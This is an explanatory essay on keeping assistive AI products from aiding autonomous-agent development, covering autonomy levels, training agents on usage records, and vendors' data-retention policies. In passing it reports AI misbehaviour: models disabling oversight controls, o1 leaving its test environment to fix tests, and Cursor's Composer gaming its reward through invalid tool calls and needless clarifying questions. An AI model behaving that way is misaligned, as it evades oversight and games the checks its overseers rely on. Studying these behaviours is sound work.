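# Designing assistive AI products so they do not pave the way for autonomous agents

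## How an assistive tool differs from an agent, and how one can lead to the other

An assistive tool is an AI product that informs, drafts or suggests while a person chooses and carries out each consequential step. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions without a human decision at each one. If someone wants a flight within a budget, an assistive tool lists options for them to choose from and book, while an agent chooses a flight and buys the ticket.

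Some people build or fund assistive tools because they think agents are dangerous and want the world to need fewer of them. But a successful tool produces records of what its users did, links to other software, customers and revenue, all of which an agent developer can use. Designers can respond with restraints, which are deliberate limits on a product's records, autonomy or permissions. A product's permissions cover everything it is technically able to read, change, send or spend on a user's behalf.

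A hypothetical literature-screening assistant illustrates the problem. Researchers writing a systematic review, which gathers all the published evidence on a question, start with a database search that may return thousands of papers, and they must decide which ones to read in full. The assistant shows each title and abstract, highlights the passages relevant to the review's criteria and suggests "include" or "exclude", but the researcher decides. The product has 5,000 users who each judge 40 papers a working day, which adds up to a million judgements in a five-day week.

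### The scale between tool and agent

Tools and agents are at opposite ends of a scale, and most products fall between them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides this scale into five levels according to the role left to the user. It calls the systems at all five levels "agents", including those at the lowest level, which are assistive tools by the definition above.

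| Level and user's role | What the user controls | The screening assistant at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work; starts or approves every action | Suggests a verdict on the paper the researcher has opened |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; can take over at any point | Screens half the list while the researcher screens the rest |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and asks for changes, with no direct takeover | Screens the whole list and asks how to treat unusual study designs |
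| 4. Approver | Signs off consequential actions; supplies passwords and other missing items | Screens the list, fetches the full texts and asks for one approval at the end |
| 5. Observer | Reads the activity log; can switch the system off | Delivers a finished selection |

Feng and colleagues classified products as they stood in June 2025. They put Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that waits in the background until the user calls on it, at level 1. They put Gemini Deep Research, a Google feature that plans and carries out web research, at level 3, and Devin, a programming agent from Cognition, at level 4. They also put GitHub Copilot Agent at level 3, although it shares the Copilot name with the level 1 product, so a brand name doesn't reliably indicate the level of a given version.

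The framework's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision. Feng and colleagues illustrate this by describing an imagined system at every level, changing only the division of labour. The model, the software and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) stay the same. A capable model can therefore stay at level 1, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a strong assistive tool. But moving from level 1 to level 4 may not require a new model either, since a release that removes some of the confirmation steps could be enough. A funder who looks only at a product's present level therefore learns little about what the company could ship next.

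They also distinguish autonomy from the range of actions a system can take. A program that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and a very narrow range of actions. Another may have access to many pieces of software and still stop to consult its user. A designer therefore has to limit autonomy and range of actions separately. If the screening assistant asks for approval before every step but holds the password to a university's whole document store, its autonomy is low but its permissions are broad.

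Feng and colleagues sketch a test for checking claims about a product's level of autonomy. An evaluator first runs the system on a set of tasks with no help from a user, then repeats the run with more and more user involvement until the success rate passes a chosen threshold. The least user involvement needed to pass determines the level. Feng and colleagues also point out that if a level 4 system needs only one click to do what a level 5 system does unaided, the two pose similar risks.

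### Where the worry comes from

The best-known early version of the tool–agent distinction is in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Karnofsky, who worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that studied the dangers of very advanced AI. He objected, among other things, that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver decide whether to follow it.

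In Karnofsky's account, agents and tools both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Programmers can choose to display the action if they can separate the calculation from the step that follows, and Karnofsky thought nearly all software allowed this. He therefore expected an advanced AI in "tool mode" to be extremely useful and much safer than the same AI as an agent.

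He considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power ahead of rivals. He answered that developers so reckless would also ignore any theory of safe agents, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. This may have been a fair reply to the institute, but it doesn't address whether the tools themselves make a reckless developer's job easier. He came closer to that question when discussing a tool that proposes what data to collect. He suggested that its developers could let it skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved to work as intended. This is sensible engineering, but removing reviews one at a time can gradually turn a tool into an agent.

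The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the essayist Gwern. Its economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much speeding up part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the total time, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. If a human overseer causes half of a trading program's delay, speeding up the rest can at most double the program's speed. Suppose a researcher using the screening assistant spends three minutes on each paper. Forty papers take two hours of the researcher's time, and a faster model can't reduce that unless someone removes the researcher from the process.

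Gwern adds that people want results and accept advice only as a substitute. A driver who consults a map, for example, would rather already be at the destination. Gwern also does not think that human involvement reliably improves quality. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, human choices won games at first, but from about 2007 players increasingly lost because of human mistakes.

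His other argument is that a system that can act learns better, because it can choose which data to examine, try something, see the result and try again. A tool can only make its best guess from the data it has. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Because an agent can also decline to act, it is at least as good as a tool once it has had enough data to learn when declining is best.

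The argument from speed is strong where customers are paying for speed. It is weaker for systematic reviews, because researchers have to defend their choice of papers to referees, and a quicker list does not help them do that. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. Judging how strong that pressure is in a particular market requires evidence from that market.

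Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is more favourable to tools. It describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform some task, including the task of developing new services. Agents are one class of product in this model, and progress does not depend on them. The report argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, and that effective human oversight is a source of value rather than an impediment. Yet it also lists as a risk that these services could make dangerous agents easier to develop. It adds that systems can learn human tasks by observation, and that wide deployment lets a developer pool experience from many users. Someone who rejects Gwern's economic argument can therefore still have reason to worry that assistive tools will make agents easier to develop.

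### The case for stopping short of full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risk rises with the amount of control a user gives up. The paper draws 14 values from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and considers how each fares as a system takes over more decisions. Privacy, safety and security get steadily worse. Efficiency and helpfulness can improve or worsen, since a more autonomous system does more of the work but also makes more of the mistakes. Two mechanisms explain much of the pattern. An error at one step feeds into the next, and each new connection increases what a faulty or hijacked system can damage. For example, an agent with access to a bank account so that it can shop for its owner could also empty the account. The analysis is a structured judgement about kinds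 of harm and does not measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, give twelve arguments for keeping what they call responsible human oversight. They cite experiments in which leading models tried to disable oversight controls after researchers had strongly nudged them towards a goal, and this evidence bears directly on whether oversight can be dropped. Their argument about job losses is weaker, because it applies just as well to a system that a person supervises.

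Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous system as one that writes and runs its own code beyond constraints set in advance, while Adewumi and colleagues define it as one that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. A level 4 screening assistant that works through a list with a fixed set of functions does neither, so the prohibition in each paper's title would not apply to it. The case for restraint at the lower levels rests on the weaker claim that every further transfer of control adds some risk, which a large enough benefit could outweigh.

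Others reject the case mainly because human involvement slows down useful work. Adewumi and colleagues answer that removing people from the work leaves them redundant, with less control over their own lives and a weaker sense of their own value. That may well be true, but it does not show that the work would go as fast with people involved. Feng and colleagues concede that where information is too complex for the user to follow, the user's interventions may introduce errors that the system would have avoided alone.

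Opponents of agents also accept that the demand is real. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, attributes the push for agents to business sense and to what users want. It also raises a harder objection to Karnofsky's picture. Engineers cannot get a docile tool just by wishing for one, it argues, because training for effectiveness tends to produce more agent-like behaviour. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. If this is right, calling a product a tool does little to stop it from behaving like an agent, and the limits have to be in the software around the model, where they constrain what it can reach.

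### Four routes from tool to agent

An assistive tool can contribute to agents in four main ways:

- Usage records can become training material for a system that makes the same decisions without the user.
- Reusable connections and permissions, which let the tool work with other software, can later let an agent act through that software.
- Users' habit of delegating can grow as the suggestions prove reliable, until they stop checking and ask for the confirmation step to go.
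- Money, staff and demand can pass from the tool to an agent project, in the same company or in another.

Different routes from assistive tool to agent need different restraints. Designers can address usage records by limiting what the product records, keeps and trains on, and reusable connections by keeping permissions narrow. They can counter the habit of delegating with decision checkpoints, where the product cannot continue until a person makes a choice. Product settings can do little about money, staff and demand. The tools for those are ownership rules, contracts that bind later owners, conditions attached to grants or investments, and the funder's decision whether to pay for the product at all.

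The restraints can also work against each other. A decision checkpoint keeps the researcher in charge of each paper, but it also produces an expert's verdict on each one. If the screening assistant stores the papers with their verdicts, the checkpoint that holds it at level 1 also produces 200,000 labelled examples a day for anyone who wants to train its replacement.

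## How records of use become training material for agents

The value of the 200,000 daily verdicts to an agent developer depends on what the product stores with them. A model can learn very little from a bare "exclude" without the abstract and the review's criteria. Developers would rather have a trajectory, an ordered record of situations, actions and results from which a model can learn to carry out a task. They can train a model to copy the recorded actions, convert users' reactions into scores that guide training, or rebuild the recorded tasks as exercises for an agent.

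### Copying what people did

*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) shows the basic procedure on a small scale. Two people spent a day doing tasks on Windows computers while a program saved an image of the screen and the mouse or keyboard action at each step. After filtering, the researchers had 312 trajectories, each of which took about three minutes to record. The recordings didn't include the reasons for the actions, so the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, write a plausible reason for each one. They then split the trajectories into single steps to make training examples. In each example, the model being trained receives the task, the current screen and a log of the earlier steps, and training makes it more likely to produce the next action and the reason written for it.

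A working product can also capture what users did after seeing a poor suggestion, which hired annotators don't normally supply. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, made use of this in CodeBuddy, a code-completion product that developers at Tencent Cloud use. When the product makes a suggestion, their system notes the code before and after the cursor. It then follows what the programmer writes in between, until they move to another file or change the surrounding code. Whatever stands in the gap at that point becomes the answer that the model should have given. A second model trims it to the length of one suggestion, and further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal data. Training then minimises

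L = −log P(final code | code before the cursor, code after the cursor),

which gets smaller as the model gives a higher probability to the version the programmer kept.

This works without anyone pressing a feedback button. It also works when the programmer doesn't accept the suggestion, because the code they type themselves fills the gap just as well.

More than 10,000 people used CodeBuddy daily and sent an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day. Dong and colleagues trained mainly on 50,000 samples, equal to less than 2% of one day's requests. Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model hadn't just learned the habits of Tencent's own staff. These figures are in-house. The team also kept changing how it extracted, filtered and mixed the data during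 those months, so the rise reflects those changes as well as the added records.

CodeBuddy's completion model is still an assistive tool, but Dong and colleagues name coding agents as the next application of their method. The reference answer would then be a verified series of changes to files instead of the single piece of code used today.

### Turning reactions into rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model to favor actions that score well on a numerical reward. A product can calculate that reward from its users' reactions. Cursor, an AI code editor, did this to train Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025), Tab runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and by September 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day.

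Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the probability that the user will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when *p*, its chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A model that maximises its reward will therefore show a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The same method works for any threshold *t*, since a reward of 1 − *t* for acceptance and −*t* for rejection gives an average of *p* − *t*. Cursor's real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

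During training, Tab makes varied suggestions. Each update makes suggestions with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely. The update follows the average of *R*(*s*, *a*) ∇log π(*a*|*s*), where *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the model takes that action, and ∇log π(*a*|*s*) is the direction in which to adjust the model to make the action more likely.

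The average has to come from the current version of the model. After an update, the existing records describe an older version's choices, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions. In September 2025, each round took one and a half to two hours. Old reactions are therefore much less useful for this method than a live product with users.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of work, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement seems to have come from the model learning when not to make a suggestion.

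*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended the method from Tab to Composer, its coding agent, which can read files, run commands and edit code. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' sessions with the current version and converts them into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for serious decline, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

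Cursor checked the results with an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users at the same time. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The Tab and Composer results are all Cursor's own figures, published without sample sizes or margins of error, and the changes in users' behaviour are small. Composer still trains mainly in simulated coding environments, and users' live reactions supplement that training.

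Cursor carried a method over from Tab, its assistive tool, to Composer, its agent, along with experience of collecting users' reactions and releasing new versions quickly. It does not report training Composer on Tab's old records. A ban on keeping those records might have made the method harder to develop, but once Cursor had the method, deleting them would not have stopped it from using the method on Composer.

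Composer's training also went wrong in two ways, one of which involved tool calls. Composer does much of its work through these calls, which are requests to other software to do things like read a file, run a search or send a message. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so the model could avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail. Training encouraged this behavior until Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

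The other problem was that training favoured asking the user a clarifying question over making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, since the rate of edits would otherwise have dropped steeply. People normally want a cautious agent to ask before a risky step, so anyone judging Composer by how often it consulted its user could have mistaken a flaw in the reward for a safety feature.

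### Rebuilding tasks as exercises and tests

Developers can use records to train an agent without having it copy the user's actions. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a practice task as an instruction, an environment and a verifier, which checks whether the agent achieved the goal. A good record of use can supply all three. The user's request becomes the instruction, copies of the files and software as they stood at the start become the environment, and the developer bases the verifier on the result the user accepted. The agent then attempts the task many times, and reinforcement learning makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely.

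Reinforcement learning can work with very few tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025), Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a model on 72 tasks from 24 scenarios in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps that include email, payments and shopping. The model attempted each task six times, and its reward for each attempt was the share of automatic tests passed. Some of these tests checked that it hadn't changed anything it shouldn't have. Training favoured the attempts that scored above the average for the same task. It used no demonstrations, and success on new tasks rose from 39.2% to 71.3%.

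When Chen and colleagues trained the same model to copy reference solutions, its success rate fell to 6.2%. This is weak evidence about the value of usage records, because the reference solutions were finished programs that the researchers had converted into a step-by-step form, not records of people at work.

Records can also help automate the evaluation of agents. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) assembles about 53,000 recordings of computer tasks, roughly 23,000 of them human demonstrations, to train a model that scores an agent's attempt from a video of it. Such a model could be valuable for tasks whose success is hard to test with a simple program.

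A finished review in the screening assistant contains a list of candidate papers, written criteria and the researchers' final selection. A developer could give an agent the list and the criteria, then score it by how closely its choices match the selection, without using any recorded clicks.

### How well other data can replace a product's records

An agent developer who can't get a product's records can pay people to make new ones, have another model generate them, or train the agent by trial and error in simulation. If these alternatives work just as well, withholding one product's records will make little difference.

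*ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares human and synthetic trajectories by training the same model on each and testing it on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 realistic desktop tasks. *ANCHOR* (2026) measures the effect of small synthetic sets on the same benchmark. The table shows both papers' results alongside those of the two smaller training experiments above.

| Study | Training material | Benchmark | Success before | Success after |
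|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 312 human trajectories | WindowsAgentArena-V2 | 14.9% | 17.2% |
| He and colleagues | The same 312, with nine model-written alternatives at each step | WindowsAgentArena-V2 | 14.9% | 36.0% |
| He and colleagues | 3,120 trajectories by Claude | WindowsAgentArena-V2 | 14.9% | 26.2% |
| Jung and colleagues | 22,500 human trajectories | OSWorld | 26.3% | 8–10% |
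| Jung and colleagues | 93,000 synthetic trajectories | OSWorld | 26.3% | 45.0% |
| *ANCHOR* | 1,000 synthetic trajectories | OSWorld | 0.93% | 7.94% |
| Chen and colleagues | Trial and error on 72 simulated tasks | AppWorld | 39.2% | 71.3% |

The scores are only comparable within a study, since the starting models and tests differ. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the human trajectories helped little by themselves but were very useful as a basis for generating more training data. Training on Claude's alternatives to each human step produced a much better agent than training on Claude's own complete runs at the same tasks. The researchers think this is because errors build up over a complete run, whereas the human record puts Claude back in a sensible situation at every step. But two people made those records in one day, so almost any developer could do the same.

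The poor result for human data in the experiment by Jung and colleagues is more surprising, because AgentNet, the dataset they used, is the largest public collection of its kind. They attribute the result to simple tasks and to mistakes by the people who recorded them. The comparison also favoured the synthetic data. The synthetic trajectories were longer, at about 30 steps on average against fewer than 20, and they covered more of the applications in the test. Some of the practice desktops came from OSWorld's example files. About four-fifths of the human trajectories came from Windows or Mac computers, while OSWorld mainly tests agents on Linux.

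The longer training on the synthetic set doesn't explain the whole gap. The model had already reached between 25% and 31% on versions of the synthetic set after about as much training as it received on the human set. The synthetic set also relied on human input, because the model that generated it imitated the style of AgentNet's instructions and worked on real spreadsheets and presentations. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether synthetic trajectories are better in general. It suggests that training on thousands of ordinary recordings can fail to improve an agent, or even make it perform worse, when the recordings don't match the work it has to do.

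Larger projects in 2026 relied heavily on generated tasks. *Qwen-CUA* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose developers built about 40,000 tasks with automatic checks and could run tens of thousands of simulated computers at once. They kept only the tasks on which the model succeeded in some but not all of eight trial runs, because it learns nothing from tasks it always completes or always fails. The agent scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld.

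Yu and colleagues began with public tutorial videos from YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili. They used a model to identify the task in each video, broke the tasks into reusable operations, and combined these into new tasks with their own checks. The resulting agent used a much smaller model and scored 80.2% on OSWorld-Verified. For comparison, *SCALECUA* (2026) gives a human success rate of 72.4% on the original OSWorld.

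Records of routine work in common software seem easy to replace, so a product that withholds them is unlikely to slow agent developers much.

### Which records are hard to replace

Recordings of rare workflows are harder to replace. *Qwen-CUA* still used hired people to record work on personalised desktops and in professional software, such as computer-aided design tools and the 3D-modelling program Blender. It explains that this work needs specialist knowledge, which an agent has trouble discovering when its only feedback is whether it completed the whole task. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) likewise observes that agents exploring on their own struggle to produce complex tasks, because their ability limits what they can find.

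This advantage is shrinking where public instructions exist. *OS-Wizard* (2026) uses tutorials to guide the automatic collection of trajectories in specialised desktop software, and reports particularly strong gains on professional applications. A procedure explained in a public video may soon be easy to reproduce, but a laboratory's unwritten way of handling an unusual kind of study would still be hard to get from any source except the people who use it.

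Expert corrections are valuable because they pair a model's mistake with a better answer. Dong and colleagues call such data a "strategic moat" for the company that owns the product, since much of it never appears on the public internet. They have an obvious interest in believing this. Their experiment is good evidence that corrections help, but it doesn't rule out that other data would too, because they compared their model with one trained on static human data, not one trained on synthetic corrections.

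Cursor's experience gives some independent support. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues found it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, and they value live reactions because simulated users introduce errors. Developers are already working on simulating users, though. The training tasks in *Qwen-CUA* include simulated users who know certain facts and reveal them only when the agent asks.

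Records of long tasks with known outcomes are probably the hardest to replace. The agent in *Qwen-CUA* did very well on OSWorld-Verified but fully completed only 18.5% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which tests long workflows. He and colleagues found that their agent did worse with a limit of 50 steps than with a limit of 30. It often failed to detect that it had finished and went on to undo its own work. More than 90% of its training trajectories had 15 steps or fewer, so they included few examples of how a long task ends.

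Developers can make artificial long tasks by joining shorter phases and checking the result of each, as *Qwen-CUA* does. It is harder to invent the outcome of real work that took weeks, such as whether colleagues later found an important paper missing from a review. Long records are also hard to learn from. Dong and colleagues point out that when a task lasts for days, it becomes difficult to tell which of the model's suggestions contributed to the final result.

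### What the screening assistant's records are worth

The ratings below are a judgement based on this evidence and on the assumption that the developer wants to build an agent that screens papers and does other parts of a systematic review.

| Record | How a developer could use it | What could replace it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, scrolling and menu choices | Copying how people operate the software | Synthetic trajectories or a few days of paid recording | Low |
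| Final list of included papers | Testing an agent's selection | Published reviews, which normally list the studies they include | Low to medium |
| Accepted and rejected suggestions, without reasons | Rewards | Paid experts or simulated users | Medium in a live product, lower in an old archive |
| Verdicts on unusual subjects or study designs | Examples of rare work | Public guides, for some fields | Medium to high |
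| Corrected suggestions, with the researcher's reason | Model answers for the cases the assistant gets wrong | Paid experts in the same field | High |
| Complete history of a review, from the criteria to the final selection | A long exercise with a known outcome | Very little public material | Highest |

A developer of general computer-use agents would rate most of these lower, because a verdict on a medical abstract doesn't help an agent edit a spreadsheet. The complete histories might still interest the developer as examples of long, careful work.

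The archive's size is a poor guide to its value, because a developer might need only a small, well-chosen part of it. Reproducing one day of verdicts, at three minutes per paper, would mean paying for 10,000 hours of researchers' time, but Dong and colleagues used only 50,000 samples, equivalent to a quarter of a day's verdicts. The comparison is rough because their samples were for code completion, a different task.

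Much of the records' value also comes from the links between them. If the product stores a verdict with the abstract, the assistant's suggestion, the researcher's reason and the final selection, a developer can use the linked record to train an agent to imitate the researcher, to reward the agent or to test it. Without those links, the verdict is little more useful to the developer than a record of a click.

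## Choosing what the product records, keeps and trains on

A product's designer can break the links that make records useful to an agent developer, or never create them. This is a form of data minimisation, the privacy practice of collecting and keeping only what a stated purpose requires. Designers can also use it to restrain agents, but they have to minimise different things than they would for privacy.

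### Whether to record, and what to link

A maker that records nothing about how its product is used has no usage data to give an agent developer. But it also can't find out why the product crashed at one university and not another, or whether last week's release made the suggestions worse, so even strict companies keep some data. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, tries to collect as little as possible about users of Lumo, its AI chat assistant. The *Lumo Privacy Policy* still allows for crash reports and for using account data to detect fraud and abuse.

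If the maker records events, it can store them separately or link them into sequences. Separate events, such as "an abstract took four seconds to load", are enough to find many faults. Some faults appear only after a particular series of steps, such as a researcher changing the review's criteria halfway through the list. Engineers need the whole series to reproduce these faults, but it is also a trajectory that could be used to train an agent.

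Security is the best reason for linking requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which sets out the terms for the company's most capable Claude models, explains that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives examples, including people who repeatedly probe the safeguards or coordinate across accounts, and agents that continue after a user has told them to stop. These are good reasons for the supplier of a powerful general model to look at linked requests, but weaker ones for the maker of a product that can only suggest "include" or "exclude", since nobody can do much damage with it. That maker mainly needs to notice stolen accounts and automated copying, and a log of logins and request counts will catch the cruder cases without storing any abstracts.

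### Why removing names leaves the training value

Removing names from a product's records protects users but does little to hinder a developer who wants to train an agent on them. The calculation that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain used to train Cursor's Tab doesn't include the user's identity, so the same records without names would train the same model.

The code editor Zed has trained a model on records of this kind for its Edit Prediction feature, which does much the same job as Tab. According to Zed's *Feedback and Training Data*, the company collects training data for this feature only from the open-source projects of users who opt in. The data can include the code near the cursor, recent changes and the model's prediction. Zed removes user IDs, email addresses and access tokens, then uses the samples to further train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a publicly available coding model.

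A user ID lets the maker link Monday's events to Tuesday's. Replacing the ID with a permanent random code still allows this, and other fields can also link events. If every verdict in the screening assistant's database came with the text of the review's criteria, anyone could reassemble a review by grouping the rows with identical criteria and sorting them by time.

Aggregate counts remove much more, because they discard the situation and the action. Suppose Cursor kept only the totals of one million suggestions shown and 300,000 accepted. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the average reward per suggestion would be 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. The team would learn that the model was doing slightly better than break-even, but not which suggestions to make more likely in which code.

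A maker can still use counts to choose between finished models, because totals for two versions show which one users prefer. A count is only safe, though, if it covers many different situations. "Eleven of the twelve researchers who saw this abstract excluded it" is an aggregate, but it is also a labelled example, so the screening assistant's maker would have to add up verdicts across papers as well as across people.

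### Where the processing happens and how long records last

Content processed on the user's own device never reaches the maker. Zed's *AI Privacy* lists local models as an option, with requests going to a server that the user has set up. With a hosted provider, each keystroke can send nearby code to that provider. A local model, however, has to be small enough for the user's hardware, and the maker's engineers can't see the cases in which it fails.

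Proton's AI assistant, Lumo, has an intermediate arrangement. According to *Lumo privacy*, the company runs openly available models on its own servers and erases each question once it has produced the answer. It stores saved chats under what it calls zero-access encryption, so that only the user can decrypt them and anyone else who obtained the stored chats could not read them. Proton's servers still have to process readable text to produce an answer, so users have to trust the company to erase it.

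An encrypted workspace would suit the screening assistant, whose users need a full history of their verdicts to write up the review. The research team could keep the history there, with the maker holding a copy it can't read. The maker's support staff then couldn't look into a faulty review unless the team showed it to them, or restore the history if the team lost its key.

The designer also has to decide how long to keep whatever the maker can read. A short limit reduces what a thief or a new owner could take, but it does very little to stop a maker that trains continuously from using the records. Cursor's training rounds for Tab take two hours, so training would have finished with each record more than 29 days before a 30-day limit required its deletion, and deleting the record doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

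A 30-day limit prevents the maker from building up complete histories, the most valuable of the assistant's records. If a review takes six months and the maker deletes each verdict after 30 days, nobody can use the maker's database to connect the early verdicts with the final selection. The limit also makes it harder to investigate a complaint about a paper that the assistant wrongly advised excluding three months earlier, though the team's own history could supply the missing record.

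### Who may train, and for what purpose

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, has trained its models on the interactions of people who use the Free, Pro and Pro+ versions of Copilot, unless they opt out. It announced the change in March in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The data it may use includes the code shown to the model, the suggestions that users accepted or modified, file names and how users moved around a project. Together these record the situation, the action and the result. GitHub may share this data with its affiliates, including Microsoft, but not with outside model providers. It reports "meaningful improvements" from earlier training on Microsoft employees' interactions, including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but gives no figures.

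Anthropic made a similar change for consumers in 2025. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) presents it as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic had previously trained only on data from users who switched the setting on. The terms cover ordinary chats and sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If users allow training, Anthropic keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days.

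| Product | Does the company train on users' interactions? | What it keeps | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot (Free, Pro, Pro+) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Inputs, accepted or edited outputs, surrounding code, navigation | Business and Enterprise customers |
| Claude (Free, Pro, Max) | Yes, unless the user switches it off | Chats and coding sessions, for five years with permission to train and 30 days without | Business and API customers; chats the user has deleted |
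| Lumo | No | Saved chats that Proton can't decrypt; crash reports | Feedback that users choose to send on one model, Apertus 1.5 |
| Zed | No, unless the user opts in and the project is open source | Usage statistics, including whether users accept edits; any conversation a user rates | Business administrators can block sharing |

GitHub and Anthropic both exclude business customers' data from training, so the type of account matters as much as the product. A researcher using a personal subscription may be supplying training data while a colleague on the university's licence is not. The promises from Zed and Proton also need careful reading. Zed's *Privacy* says the company collects data "only if you say yes", but also that usage statistics are on until the user turns them off. Optional feedback on Proton's Lumo goes to both Proton and the university research teams behind Apertus.

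GitHub's stated purpose, to train and improve its AI models, covers agents as well as tools that make suggestions. A maker that wants to rule out training agents would need narrower wording. For example, the wording might allow the screening assistant's records to train a model that highlights passages, but forbid their use for any model that selects papers or makes tool calls without a person.

This limit is hard to enforce by wording alone, because a model trained to suggest verdicts can also deliver them without a person's help. The limit is firmer if the trained model is narrow, such as a small program that can only score how relevant a sentence is. But a maker who chooses a narrow model gives up most of the improvement that CodeBuddy and Cursor got from training their main models on users' behaviour.

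### Privacy is a different aim

Neither Zed nor Proton gives slowing agents as a reason for its policy. Proton describes Lumo as part of its mission to make privacy and security the default on the internet. Zed presents its policy as respect for users. Its editor includes its own agent and works with agents from other companies.

Protecting users' privacy and avoiding helping the development of autonomous agents lead to different rules. Zed publishes its Edit Prediction training dataset online. The users consented and Zed removed their identities, which is respectable by privacy standards, but any agent developer can download the data. Consent may settle the privacy question, but it doesn't make a user's corrections less useful for training an agent.

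Conversely, a restrained maker could store every customer's name, employer and monthly usage without helping agents at all, although a privacy campaigner might object. A funder who sees the promise "we don't train on your data" should therefore ask what happens to anonymised records and to records that users volunteer. The promise may still be a useful restraint, but the company could change it in ways that satisfy privacy-minded customers and also help agent developers.

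### What the model's supplier keeps

Many makers of assistive tools rent the underlying model from another company. If the screening assistant used a rented model, it would send the criteria and an abstract to that company each time it suggested a verdict, regardless of what the maker stored in its own database.

OpenAI does not train on data sent through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models, unless the customer opts in. By default, it keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, or longer if needed to comply with the law or prevent harm. Customers can seek OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, which means it keeps no prompts or answers after processing them, with narrow exceptions such as images flagged as possible child abuse material.

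Even with approval, the parts of the API that manage conversations, files or agents for the developer are not eligible for zero retention and can keep their contents until the developer deletes them. An engineer who uses one of these to save a few days' work lets the supplier hold linked sequences. The basic chat feature, to which the product sends the relevant text each time, can run without that storage.

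In June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers its most capable models, overriding existing zero-retention arrangements. Zed says it "cannot opt out" of the rule, although Anthropic's commitment not to train on the data still applies. The shorter promise on Zed's privacy page, that suppliers discard queries after processing, omits this exception.

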